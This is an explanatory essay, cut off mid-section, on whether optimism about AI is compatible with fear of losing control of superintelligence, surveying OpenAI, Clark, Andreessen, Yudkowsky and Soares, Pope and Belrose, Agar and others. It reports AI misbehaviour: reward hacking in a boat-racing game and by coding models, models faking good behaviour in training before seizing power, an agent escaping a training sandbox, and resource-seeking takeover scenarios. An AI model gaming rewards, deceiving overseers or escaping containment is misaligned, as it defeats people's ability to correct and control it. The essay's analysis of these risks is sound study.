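# Technological optimism and concern about controlling superintelligence: whether the two are compatible

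## What the dispute is about

Many people who work on AI expect enormous benefits from it and also fear that humans could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, expressed a version of this position in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman gave human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how far it may surpass people.

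People disagree about whether someone can coherently be both optimistic about technology and concerned about controlling superintelligence. They also disagree about whether the benefits depend on keeping control or would arrive anyway, and about whether the talk of safety is sincere or a pretext for slowing the technology down and holding back competitors. They often argue about all of this at once, using words that each side understands a little differently.

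### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. People who expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI usually argue that there is nothing special about the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects disaster from the technology, gives the example of the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The example shows that AI can pass through the human level very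 quickly, but it applies only partly to running a laboratory or a ministry, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

The stage could be shorter still if AI systems take over AI research. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the next round. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in the talk *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that AI was at first useless for developing AI, then sped up programmers slightly, and had now reached the stage where it "improves bits of the next AI". Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. The main worry about full self-improvement is that each new generation might arrive before people have finished checking the last.

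Control, in the broad sense at issue, is people's lasting ability to understand, direct, correct and stop AI systems. An off switch is not enough, because an operator who cannot tell what a system is doing will not know when to stop it. The switch may also be too disruptive to use, as when a ministry can shut down its AI only by halting every pension payment.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the literature on losing control for never defining control, and they propose a wider definition. On their account, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could therefore command their AI systems and still fail to get what they care about, just as a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. Enough disruption can also make people lose control in this sense, even if no AI gains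 it. Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to somebody, so one group may have it where another has lost it.

In OpenAI's statement, "control of the future" sounds like the wider idea, but the limits the company proposes apply to AI systems. Writers on the subject often assume that losing control of the systems means losing control of the future, but Chin and colleagues observe that they do not always explain how one would lead to the other.

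*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a literature review, describes one route to loss of control, proposed in 2022, in which a model fakes good behaviour during training, wins people's trust, and seizes power after its release. The *International AI Safety Report* also recognises a passive route, without scheming, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Altman has made a similar distinction, saying that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

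Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Loss of control would not always be existential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that people might never regain control and yet escape extinction or catastrophe, though they would probably be stuck in a worse future than they could have had. Bensinger and colleagues expect everyone to die if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has called 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and has elsewhere put the existential threat above 50 per cent. The second figure has no deadline, so the two need not conflict. Both are one expert's judgement, and nobody has a way to measure this risk.

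Alignment means that an AI system's aims match what its developers or humanity intend. Developers and humanity may intend different things, and the definition does not specify whose intentions count. The best-known small example of alignment going wrong involves a boat race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things, receives a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race fast, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough stand-in for racing well. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could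 circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

The program got more of exactly what its trainers rewarded, so it had not malfunctioned. Clark and Amodei concluded that people often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with it, and sooner or later a program finds a way to score well on the proxy without doing what they want. They suggested remedies, such as having the program imitate human players or letting people grade its attempts, but warned that remedies can fail too. A program that has learned from many games that driving off the road does little harm might apply that lesson where driving off the road does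 great harm.

The same pattern appears in far more capable systems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave current coding models hard programming problems and found that nearly all of them searched for an existing solution when they were supposed to work one out. Researchers disagree about why. Gui calls the behaviour a shortcut that models learn in poorly sealed training environments, which suggests that better environments would prevent much of it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead attributes such failures to the combination of a capable model and a proxy goal, whatever the details of training. If that is right, better training environments will not be enough to prevent them.

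A boat going round in circles is badly aligned but fully under control, because anyone can see what it is doing and turn it off. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that a much more advanced AI with motives quite alien to ours might also follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The opposite case is possible too. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People would then be relying on its goodwill and could not correct it if they had misjudged it.

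Steering means deliberately influencing what AI is built, how fast and under what safeguards, to make some futures more likely. A company steers when it chooses which tests a model must pass before release, and governments steer when they write a treaty. Steering is possible only if AI's course is still open, as the *International AI Safety Report* holds it is. It does not have to involve stopping development. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

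### Three claims

The consistency claim says that one person can rationally hold both attitudes. Some people do hold both. Clark professed optimism and deep fear in a single speech, and evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, is "quite positive" about the alignment of current models and very worried about future ones. Because people often hold contradictory views, the existence of such people is weak evidence for the claim, and surveys can show how common the combination is but not whether it is reasonable. Settling the matter takes argument about whether the attitudes conflict, or whether the grounds for one undercut the other, and much will depend on what "optimism" means. The claim could be true even if both the hopes and the fears are mistaken, since a person can be wrong about both and still be consistent.

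Abundance is a state in which AI has made goods, health and knowledge far more plentiful than today, and the dependence claim is that abundance requires control. Taken strictly, this is a strong claim, because a single workable route to lasting abundance under an AI that nobody could correct would refute it. A milder version, that abundance is much less likely without control, is easier to defend, but someone who accepts it could still argue that some loss of control is a risk worth taking. Control is not sufficient for abundance in either version. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes a world of widespread flourishing and adds that "this outcome is not guaranteed". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for human control and also for power to be widely spread. The second condition is separate because a small group that controlled superintelligence could keep the gains for itself.

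Evidence on dependence is indirect because there is no superintelligence to observe. Economic models can show what follows from stated assumptions about growth and risk. Systems in use show how well safeguards work at present levels of ability, and other dangerous technologies offer historical analogies, some closer than others. All of this evidence requires extrapolation, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that even for existing models, test scores do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

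The cover claim is that people who voice fear about AI are really after something else, such as slowing progress they dislike or saddling rivals with costly rules, a form of what economists call regulatory capture. The useful evidence is conduct, such as where money goes, what a company lobbies for, and whether it gives anything up because of its professed worries. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Giving up a competitive advantage is some evidence of sincerity, but the description is the company's own, and it appears in a post asking for rules that would also bind its competitors.

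Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on OpenAI's post, reads its proposal as an elaborate "way of saying there are no limits". This is nearly the reverse of the cover claim, because Downes objects that the company would restrain too little. Clark accuses unnamed people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. Evidence for one of these accusations does not support the others.

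The three claims are independent. If a superintelligence with generous aims would make everyone prosperous whether or not anyone could stop it, the dependence claim is false, but a person could still sensibly hope for that system while dreading that developers will build a different one. If the strict dependence claim is true, the two attitudes remain compatible, but each limits how strong the other can be. Someone who puts the chance of permanently losing control at 30 per cent cannot consistently put the chance of lasting abundance above 70 per cent.

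Whether a speaker is sincere is a separate question from whether the argument is sound. A lobbyist may repeat a sound argument for control without believing it. So the cover claim could be true of some speakers while the other two claims also hold, and exposing those speakers would not change the strength of the arguments. It would, though, be a good reason to stop taking their word for things that outsiders cannot check, such as what happens in a company's internal tests.

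### AI in December 2026

Even OpenAI still describes superintelligence as a future development, but it credits existing AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening cyber defence. Coding agents, which plan and carry out programming work step by step, now take on tasks across entire software projects with substantial autonomy. OpenAI's pause in September came after one of its agents escaped from a training sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it.

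## Whether high hopes for AI and fear of losing control are consistent

Optimism about AI can mean expecting it to become very powerful, perhaps soon (capability optimism), or expecting the results to be good (outcome optimism). People often shift from one to the other without noticing. In ordinary use "techno-optimism" covers both, so Häggström (2024) begins *On optimism and pessimism* by explaining that the post concerns consequences rather than speed.

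In the October 2025 talk, Clark uses "optimist" in the capability sense. He defines technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, and technology optimists as people who think that it can be built, that it is powerful and confusing, and that it might arrive soon. By that definition, Bensinger and colleagues are technology optimists, even though they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Capability optimism is compatible with a fear of losing control. If anything, the fear presupposes it, since people don't worry about a machine they think is impossible to build.

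Clark goes further, expressing optimism about people's ability to align AI, but then adds in the talk that "success isn't certain" and, a moment later, "I am also deeply afraid". In Clark's account, developers grow these systems more than they design them, and end up with something more complex than anyone could have planned. As the systems get smarter, they acquire more complicated goals, and they behave strangely when those goals don't quite fit what people want. For example, when a friend of Clark's announces plans during manic episodes, such as going to work in Antarctica, Clark suggests getting some sleep and reconsidering the next day, while a current chatbot might well applaud the plan. Clark also cannot rule out that a system that helps design its successor will one day have its own preferences about the design.

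Clark's hope depends on people paying attention to these problems and working on them. Fear helps support that hope, because worried people have more reason to do the work.

### How much optimism leaves room for fear

Outcome optimism comes in different strengths, and the strongest rules out the fear of losing control. In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher (2022) defines techno-optimism as the stance that good outweighs bad, or will, and that technology does much to bring this about. Its strength depends on how far the good prevails, how certain this is, and how much of it is due to technology. A strong techno-optimist holds that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A moderate one holds that the good is more likely than not to prevail, with technology playing an important part. A weak one need only hold that the good might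 prevail by a small margin.

Strong techno-optimists are certain of a good outcome, so they cannot also take seriously the chance of a disastrous loss of control. Moderate optimists think a good outcome is more likely than not, which still allows an almost 50% chance of disaster. Weak optimists think only that a good outcome is possible, so they can consider disaster nearly certain. This weak definition fits almost everyone, since most people who expect disaster still think it avoidable. Danaher concedes that a mere possibility may be too little to sustain an optimistic stance, though it gives some reason to hope and to act.

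Königs, in a reply to Danaher, contrasts this definition with a simpler one, on which techno-optimists believe only that technology makes the world better. Danaher rejects the simpler definition because giving everyone one extra ice cream a week could improve a bad world and still leave it bad. The choice of definition matters for AI because someone can believe that technology generally makes things better while expecting AI to be an exception that kills everyone, but they can't also believe that the good will prevail in the end.

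Danaher rejects the strong versions of technological optimism, mainly because nobody knows enough about future technology to support them, and defends a modest one. It holds that technology will possibly, perhaps probably, help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends in part on what people do together. Believing this makes people more likely to act, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it. The evidence that belief encourages action comes from psychology, including studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence events tended to do better. This is weak support for a claim about humanity. A patient's confidence can lower stress and improve habits, but a society's optimism has no such direct effect on how well an AI system is tested, and confidence could just as easily make a laboratory careless. Danaher guards against this by excluding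 the belief that everything will be fine and one can sit back.

The remaining view is conditional optimism, which holds that the results will be very good if certain conditions, such as control, are met. The physicist Max Tegmark expressed this view in Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book *Life 3.0*. He was optimistic "that if we do the right things, the outcome will be great", which differs from being confident that the Sun will rise whatever anyone does.

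How good an outcome would be is separate from how probable it is. A traveller who has seen cracks in a bridge can still correctly say, "If the bridge holds, we will be home by dark." Similarly, a person can believe that AI would bring great benefits if people do the right things, without taking a view on how likely they are to do them.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a person thinks advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well and a 20 per cent chance of ending in a permanent and disastrous loss of control. She values a world without advanced AI at 1, the good outcome at 100 and the disaster at 0. The expected value of going ahead is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, far more than 1, so she strongly favours AI.

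Now someone offers her a safeguard that would cut the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 15. The expected worth rises to 85. The safeguard is worth 5 to her, or five times as much as the whole world as it stands, and removing the risk altogether would be worth 20. She will pay a good deal for either, and she will pay it because she thinks so well of AI. If her hopes were smaller, the same safeguard would be worth less:

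| Worth of the good outcome | Expected worth at 80% | Expected worth at 85% | Value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 850 | 50 |

In general, if the good outcome is worth B and the bad one L, raising the chance of the good one by d adds d × (B − L) to the expected value. The larger the hoped-for benefit, then, the more reducing the risk is worth. It is worth even more if she counts the disaster as worse than nothing. If she values the disaster at −100, the safeguard in the example would be worth 10.

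Someone who values success with AI at 100 and the present at 1 should prefer the gamble to a world without AI even if the chance of success were only 2 per cent. Very high hopes are therefore a reason to reduce the risk but also a reason not to give up on the technology, and a reckless person could use the second reason to excuse almost anything.

It also matters whether the safeguard takes money or time. If it costs money for testing and research, a larger benefit from AI justifies spending more on safety. If it takes time, the delay uses up part of the benefit, so a larger benefit increases both the loss from waiting and the value of the safeguard. She could give up just under 6 per cent of the benefit to gain the five points, whether the benefit is 10 or 1,000. How much delay that allows depends on whose benefits she counts. If she counts only forty years of benefit to people now alive,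 a year's delay loses a fortieth of the total and must add about two percentage points of safety to be worthwhile. If she expects the benefits to last a thousand years, less than a tenth of a point is enough. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off, but even this rough version shows that high hopes alone do not settle how fast to develop AI.

### Andreessen's premise

The best-known statement of the opposing view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), emphasizes the harm of delay. It argues that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only unlimited source of growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem. Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorses accelerationism, which for AI means developing it as fast as possible with few or no special restraints. He argues that AI could prevent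 deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names for what it describes as a sixty-year campaign of demoralization. The firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about it.

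The point about lives is reasonable. If AI is going to cure diseases, a year's delay means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived, so anyone who proposes a delay should explain what it would achieve. In the example's terms, Andreessen puts the chance of a bad outcome at zero instead of 20 per cent. If that were right, safeguards against losing control would have no benefit and every year of waiting would only do harm. Anyone who starts from the same premise should reach much the same conclusion.

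So the disagreement is over the premise that AI does not differ in kind from earlier technologies. According to the manifesto, people "will always be the masters of technology". A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) had described AI as owned and controlled by people "like any other technology". His reason, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), is that AI is not a living being with billions of years of evolution behind it, so the idea that it will decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error". Fortune (2023) reports his comparison of AI to a toaster, which has no goals and is not going to come alive.

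AI may well not be alive, but that is not enough for the argument to succeed. The boat-racing program of 2016 was not alive, and it still pursued points in a way its trainers had not wanted. A system can act towards an end that people did not choose whether or not it has experiences, and Clark says that the question of AI sentience is not "load-bearing" for the fear or for the policies that follow from it. The argument needs the premise that people can always correct or stop a system that pursues an end, however capable it becomes. The boat-racing program does not refute that premise, since anybody could have switched it off, but the fact that toasters are not alive does not establish it either.

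Other passages of the manifesto are hard to reconcile with the premise. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff", calls AI a universal problem solver and compares it to the Philosopher's Stone. These descriptions set AI apart from ordinary appliances. A technology could have unprecedented benefits and ordinary risks, but that combination needs an argument, because the ability to find its own way to a result is a large part of what would make such a system both useful and hard to supervise. The manifesto also quotes with approval the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and not predetermined. If so, people would have to secure permanent human mastery and could not assume it.

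Andreessen grants that machines take some decisions away from people, but argues that the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for this. That may be true of a navigation app, because its user can take those decisions back.

### The exception for superintelligence

People who want to halt superintelligence often hear that they are pessimists about technology in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute respond in *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call themselves "much more optimistic and gung-ho than the average person" about nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology, drug development and more, and they expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. Andreessen also supports nuclear power, and his manifesto describes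 the failure to build more of it as perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

They write that superintelligence is the exception because other technologies do not think for themselves, plot ways to escape or build still more powerful technology. A critic could call this special pleading, which means exempting one case from a rule without a relevant difference. Whether that criticism is right depends on why optimism about technology has so often been right.

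Optimism about technology rests largely on people's ability to learn from accidents. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers studied what had gone wrong and built much safer aircraft. Tegmark tells Vice a similar story about fire, which people mishandled many times before they invented the fire extinguisher. In both cases, enough people survived to learn from the mistakes, and the technology did not resist being fixed. A superintelligence with aims of its own might resist, and after a bad enough failure there would be nobody left to learn from it. Someone can therefore consistently be optimistic about technology in general and fear losing control of superintelligence, because the usual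 reasons for optimism may not apply to it.

The exception Yudkowsky and Soares make for superintelligence is less clear-cut than they suggest. An engineered pathogen can also spread without human direction, and it could kill too many people for anyone to learn much from the experience. Nielsen lists pathogens and self-replicating nanobots among the possible routes to catastrophe, while Yudkowsky and Soares list biotechnology and nanotechnology among the things they favour. They can answer that a virus does not outthink the people trying to contain it. That difference is real, but the exception then depends on planning and resistance, and whether superintelligence would plan against people is in dispute. Superintelligence thinks for itself by definition, but the claim that it would plot to escape is a prediction.

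Yudkowsky and Soares support the prediction with an argument about narrow targets. Suppose someone forecasts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One could write hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it would still be very unlikely, because it is so specific and nothing is pushing the world towards it. They think a future that is good for humans is specific in the same way, and that AI systems with other aims would head for one of the countless alternatives. But they allow that a narrow outcome can happen if the dominant forces in the world are working towards it. AI developers are trying to make systems that are good for people, so the argument works only if their efforts mostly fail. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they will, writing that current methods give humans very little ability to choose where an AI steers. Clark is optimistic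 about the successors to those methods, and the whale example doesn't show which view is right.

### Optimism for people who take part

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, came to the subject through what the essay calls a personal crisis over whether to work on science and technology. Nielsen observes that many people assume they can be optimistic about the future only by denying existential risk. The essay distinguishes wise optimism, which fully acknowledges the risk and works to overcome it, from foolish optimism, which is like a cancer patient deciding to "choose optimism" and carrying on as though nothing were wrong. The comparison is a good argument against denial, but it assumes that the risk is real. Andreessen thinks it isn't and that the warnings are frightening people needlessly, and Nielsen admits that accelerationist optimism is foolish only "if there really is xrisk".

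Nielsen fears more than a machine that disobeys. Growing knowledge might eventually uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage, and superintelligence would hasten their discovery. A doomsday cult could use a perfectly obedient system to do such damage. Solving technical alignment could even make matters worse, because reliable systems sell better and so speed up development. Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up capabilities together with safety in this wide sense, including the kinds of safety that markets do not supply. Buterin (2023) takes a compatible position in *My techno-optimism*, replying to Andreessen that the direction of technology matters as well as the amount.

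Another position between the two camps is techno-humanism, a term from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A techno-humanist can accept nearly everything Andreessen believes about the past. On this view, technology and free markets have made people healthier and richer because people who are free to decide for themselves push the world, on the whole, towards what people value. This depends on humans making the decisions. If AI systems make more and more of them, the same freedom will push the world towards whatever those systems value, which might turn out well or badly. A techno-humanist can think a good result is more likely and still want to understand minds, institutions and human values much better first, because people who lose control of the world cannot start again. The argument explains why AI might break a pattern that held for centuries, and it doesn't assume that AI will be hostile.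 It leaves open how much understanding would be enough.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, would drop terms like "optimism" altogether. His *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* argues that spectators start from the present and estimate the odds of what will happen, while participants weigh options by starting from success and working back to what it requires. For Drexler the crucial requirement is superintelligence that people can steer, because without it nothing else matters. Planners can therefore assume it, without being naive, when they think about everything else. For instance, superintelligence could exploit any flaw in software, so security would more or less require programs with mathematical proofs of correctness. Writing those proofs for the world's software is far too much work for people, but steerable AI could do it.

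The formula from the example gives Drexler some support, because the value of a safeguard, d × (B − L), does not include the overall chance of success. A person deciding whether to fund safety research needs to know how much the research would shift the odds, but does not need to know the odds themselves.

But this holds only when the sacrifice is fixed. When the sacrifice is delay, the overall odds matter too. The person who gave a good outcome 80 per cent would give up just under 6 per cent of its value to raise the odds by five points. Someone who gives it only 10 per cent would give up a third of its value for the same five points, because they raise her chances by half. It is unsurprising, then, that Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop while Clark wants it to pay attention. Drexler's method can also lead planners to overlook an option. A planner who always assumes that people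 can steer superintelligence will see little point in a treaty to hold off building it, although the treaty is most valuable if people cannot steer it.

### Probabilities and what to do about them

A person can consistently think a good outcome from AI would be magnificent whether they put its chance at 99 per cent or 1 per cent. Showing that hope and fear are compatible therefore removes a bad objection to people like Clark, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to share their hopes or their fears.

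Getting the probabilities right is much harder. Häggström describes a graph by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that shows how difficult alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with building a steam engine, the Apollo project and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science) in between, in order of difficulty. Olah advised spreading one's belief across the scale and then working to narrow it. Nielsen explains why narrowing it by argument is hard. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so it is poor evidence of what a superhuman intelligence would find. People who do think of a convincing route also have good reason not to share it.

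Häggström adds that mistaken pessimism about solving alignment might discourage some researchers, but many would continue because the problem is interesting. Mistaken pessimism about whether people can agree not to build a dangerous system can be self-fulfilling, because a company or country that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to hold back. Häggström sees this second mistake in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The report was hopeful about alignment, but it dismissed the idea that China might hold back without being forced to and recommended that the United States race.

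People respond differently to the fear of losing control of AI, even when they share it, and can do so without contradicting themselves. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts a few weeks at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in public, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI, with more outside observers. Franzen was unpersuaded by the talk of extinction and worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

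## Whether the benefits depend on control

The claim that superintelligence will benefit people only if they control it is about as old as the idea of superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that would far surpass any person at all intellectual work. It could design its own successors, and this recursive self-improvement would soon leave people far behind. Good held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

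Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote this passage almost always leave out the proviso. The proviso is odd because people would already need some control over the machine before they could believe its advice on how to control it. Advice on controlling a machine that people didn't understand would be more useful if it came from a weaker one that they did. In a 1998 biographical note, which Good's former assistant gave to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should now read "extinction", because competition between countries would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

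### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the proviso, as later writers have filled it in, goes roughly like this:

1. If people build a superintelligence, it will largely decide what happens in the world.
2. By default, its aims will not match people's aims.
3. What a superintelligence does not aim at will not reliably happen.
4. So people can count on abundance only if they control the superintelligence or align it.

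This is weaker than saying that there can be no abundance without control. The third premise is only that unintended things will not *reliably* happen, so they could still happen by luck. The conclusion also allows for alignment in place of control, although people who relied on alignment alone would have no remedy if they had misjudged the system.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Its defenders usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Studying more chemistry, for example, will not determine whether a chemist wants to cure a disease or poison a city. Defenders use the thesis to respond to people who hope that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and do it. But the thesis does not show that bad goals are likely, only that they are possible.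 Similarly, a keyboard can produce almost any string of letters, but most of what people type makes sense because they press the keys on purpose.

The defenders therefore also need a reason to think that developers will miss their target. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar 2016), a reply to Bostrom, retells two of Bostrom's examples. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might wire electrodes into their brains. These examples are no longer convincing as stories about misunderstanding, since any current chatbot can interpret such requests correctly. But a system can interpret a request correctly and still have been trained to pursue a different goal.

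Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes two ways this can happen. In outer misalignment, the developer rewards the wrong thing, as the trainers of the boat-racing program did. In inner misalignment, the developer rewards the right thing, but the system learns a different aim that happened to score well in training, and the difference shows only after release. Similarly, natural selection made sex pleasant because it led to children, but people invented contraception and kept the pleasure.

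A mismatch of aims might still be harmless, as it is between a stamp collector and a birdwatcher. The argument that it would cause harm rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. In Thompson's example, an AI that has to clean a factory does better if it can gather supplies. A superintelligence with no ill will towards people could therefore still come into conflict with them over land, energy and the off switch. But the thesis shows only that acquiring resources is useful. A system may have other aims that stop it from doing so, just as other aims stop nearly all postmen from stealing a car to finish their rounds sooner.

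The claim that AI would take over "by default" describes what would happen if people did nothing to prevent it, and developers are working to prevent it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think there are reasonable arguments that AI would take over without a concerted effort to prevent it. Someone can accept those arguments and still expect the effort to succeed.

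### If control comes easily

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine-learning researchers, expect control to succeed. Their essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, according to a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). They argue that developers have far more power over an AI than anyone has over a person. Parents and employers can only praise and punish from outside, while developers can directly adjust the connections inside an artificial neural network. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, wiping the system's memory each time so that it cannot adapt to the tests. Pope and Belrose expect this process to continue to very high levels of capability, because each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next.

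Critics doubt that access amounts to control. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* stresses the huge gap between having the numbers that make up a network and understanding what the network is doing, and describes research on closing that gap as slow. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, objects that some future systems will keep learning after release, so they will no longer be the systems that developers tested. Belrose has answered that the tests can include a period of such learning, which is a good answer if a few simulated weeks resemble years of real work.

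The generation-to-generation argument matters most, because it is the only part of the case that covers superintelligence. It works if each generation shares its overseers' aims and can pass them on. If developers have something weaker, such as enough monitoring to get useful work out of a system that would misbehave if it could, the process could go smoothly for several generations and then fail at the first task too difficult for people to check. Small risks also add up. If ten handovers were independent and each 97 per cent safe, the chance that all would succeed would be about 74 per cent. Pope and Belrose could reply that handovers will become safer as the tools improve, but nobody can test this yet on systems that exceed human ability in nearly everything.

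Pope also cites the record of arguments made before there was any AI worth discussing. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he says that many of them "turned out to be totally wrong". Some were wrong, including the fear that machines would take every instruction literally. But the predictions about superintelligence have not been tested, because no superintelligence exists yet.

Even if Pope and Belrose are right, their argument doesn't refute the claim that abundance depends on control, because that condition could be easy to meet. Their argument does affect how much effort and delay control is worth.

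### Agar on delay

Agar, a philosopher, admits that nobody has solved the control problem, but thinks that people can rationally expect to solve it. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could yet build a battery that would last for 600, but engineers only had to continue what they were doing. Nobody has a comparable idea of how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, so it would be silly to start building a cage for one. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem. On this view, progress in AI will produce the solution, so slowing AI down would also delay the solution.

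Agency, the capacity to make plans and act on them, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the first machines with harmful goals to be similarly clumsy. For example, a medical system with the goal of giving people cancer would have to recommend tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody would notice. Programmers would fix the fault and try again, as parents correct a child, until the machines were both capable and well behaved.

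Agar was right that agency would arrive gradually, and developers have had many chances to correct their systems. But the comparison with batteries is poor, because a longer range is what battery engineers want, while making an AI more capable does not in itself make it more controllable. Unlike a battery, an AI may also recognise when it is being tested. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a capable system might fake good behaviour, in which case developers would learn less from correcting it than they thought. A neural network also usually lacks the "offending lines of code" that Agar imagined programmers rewriting.

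Agar's second argument does not require a solution to be certain. A morning jog briefly raises the risk of a fatal heart attack, but healthy people still go jogging because the benefits are larger. Agar argues that a very improbable disaster should likewise not hold up AI that could find patterns in cancer too complicated for doctors to see. This is sound if the disaster really is that improbable, but Agar supports that only with the argument about gradual agency. A jogger also accepts the risk for one person, whereas the developers of a superintelligence would accept it for everybody. And a jogger with chest pains would see a doctor first. How long it is worth delaying AI for safety checks is a quantitative question, which economists have tried to answer with models of growth and extinction. Agar and Bostrom hardly differ on whether the benefits depend on control, since Agar also expects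 good results because he expects people to guide the machines.

### Trading with a superintelligence nobody can stop

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, goes much further and asks what would happen if control failed. He assumes that the superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. To do this it needs zinc, which it can either buy from people or steal. Thompson then makes the human position worse in steps and works out at each one whether the AI would take everything.

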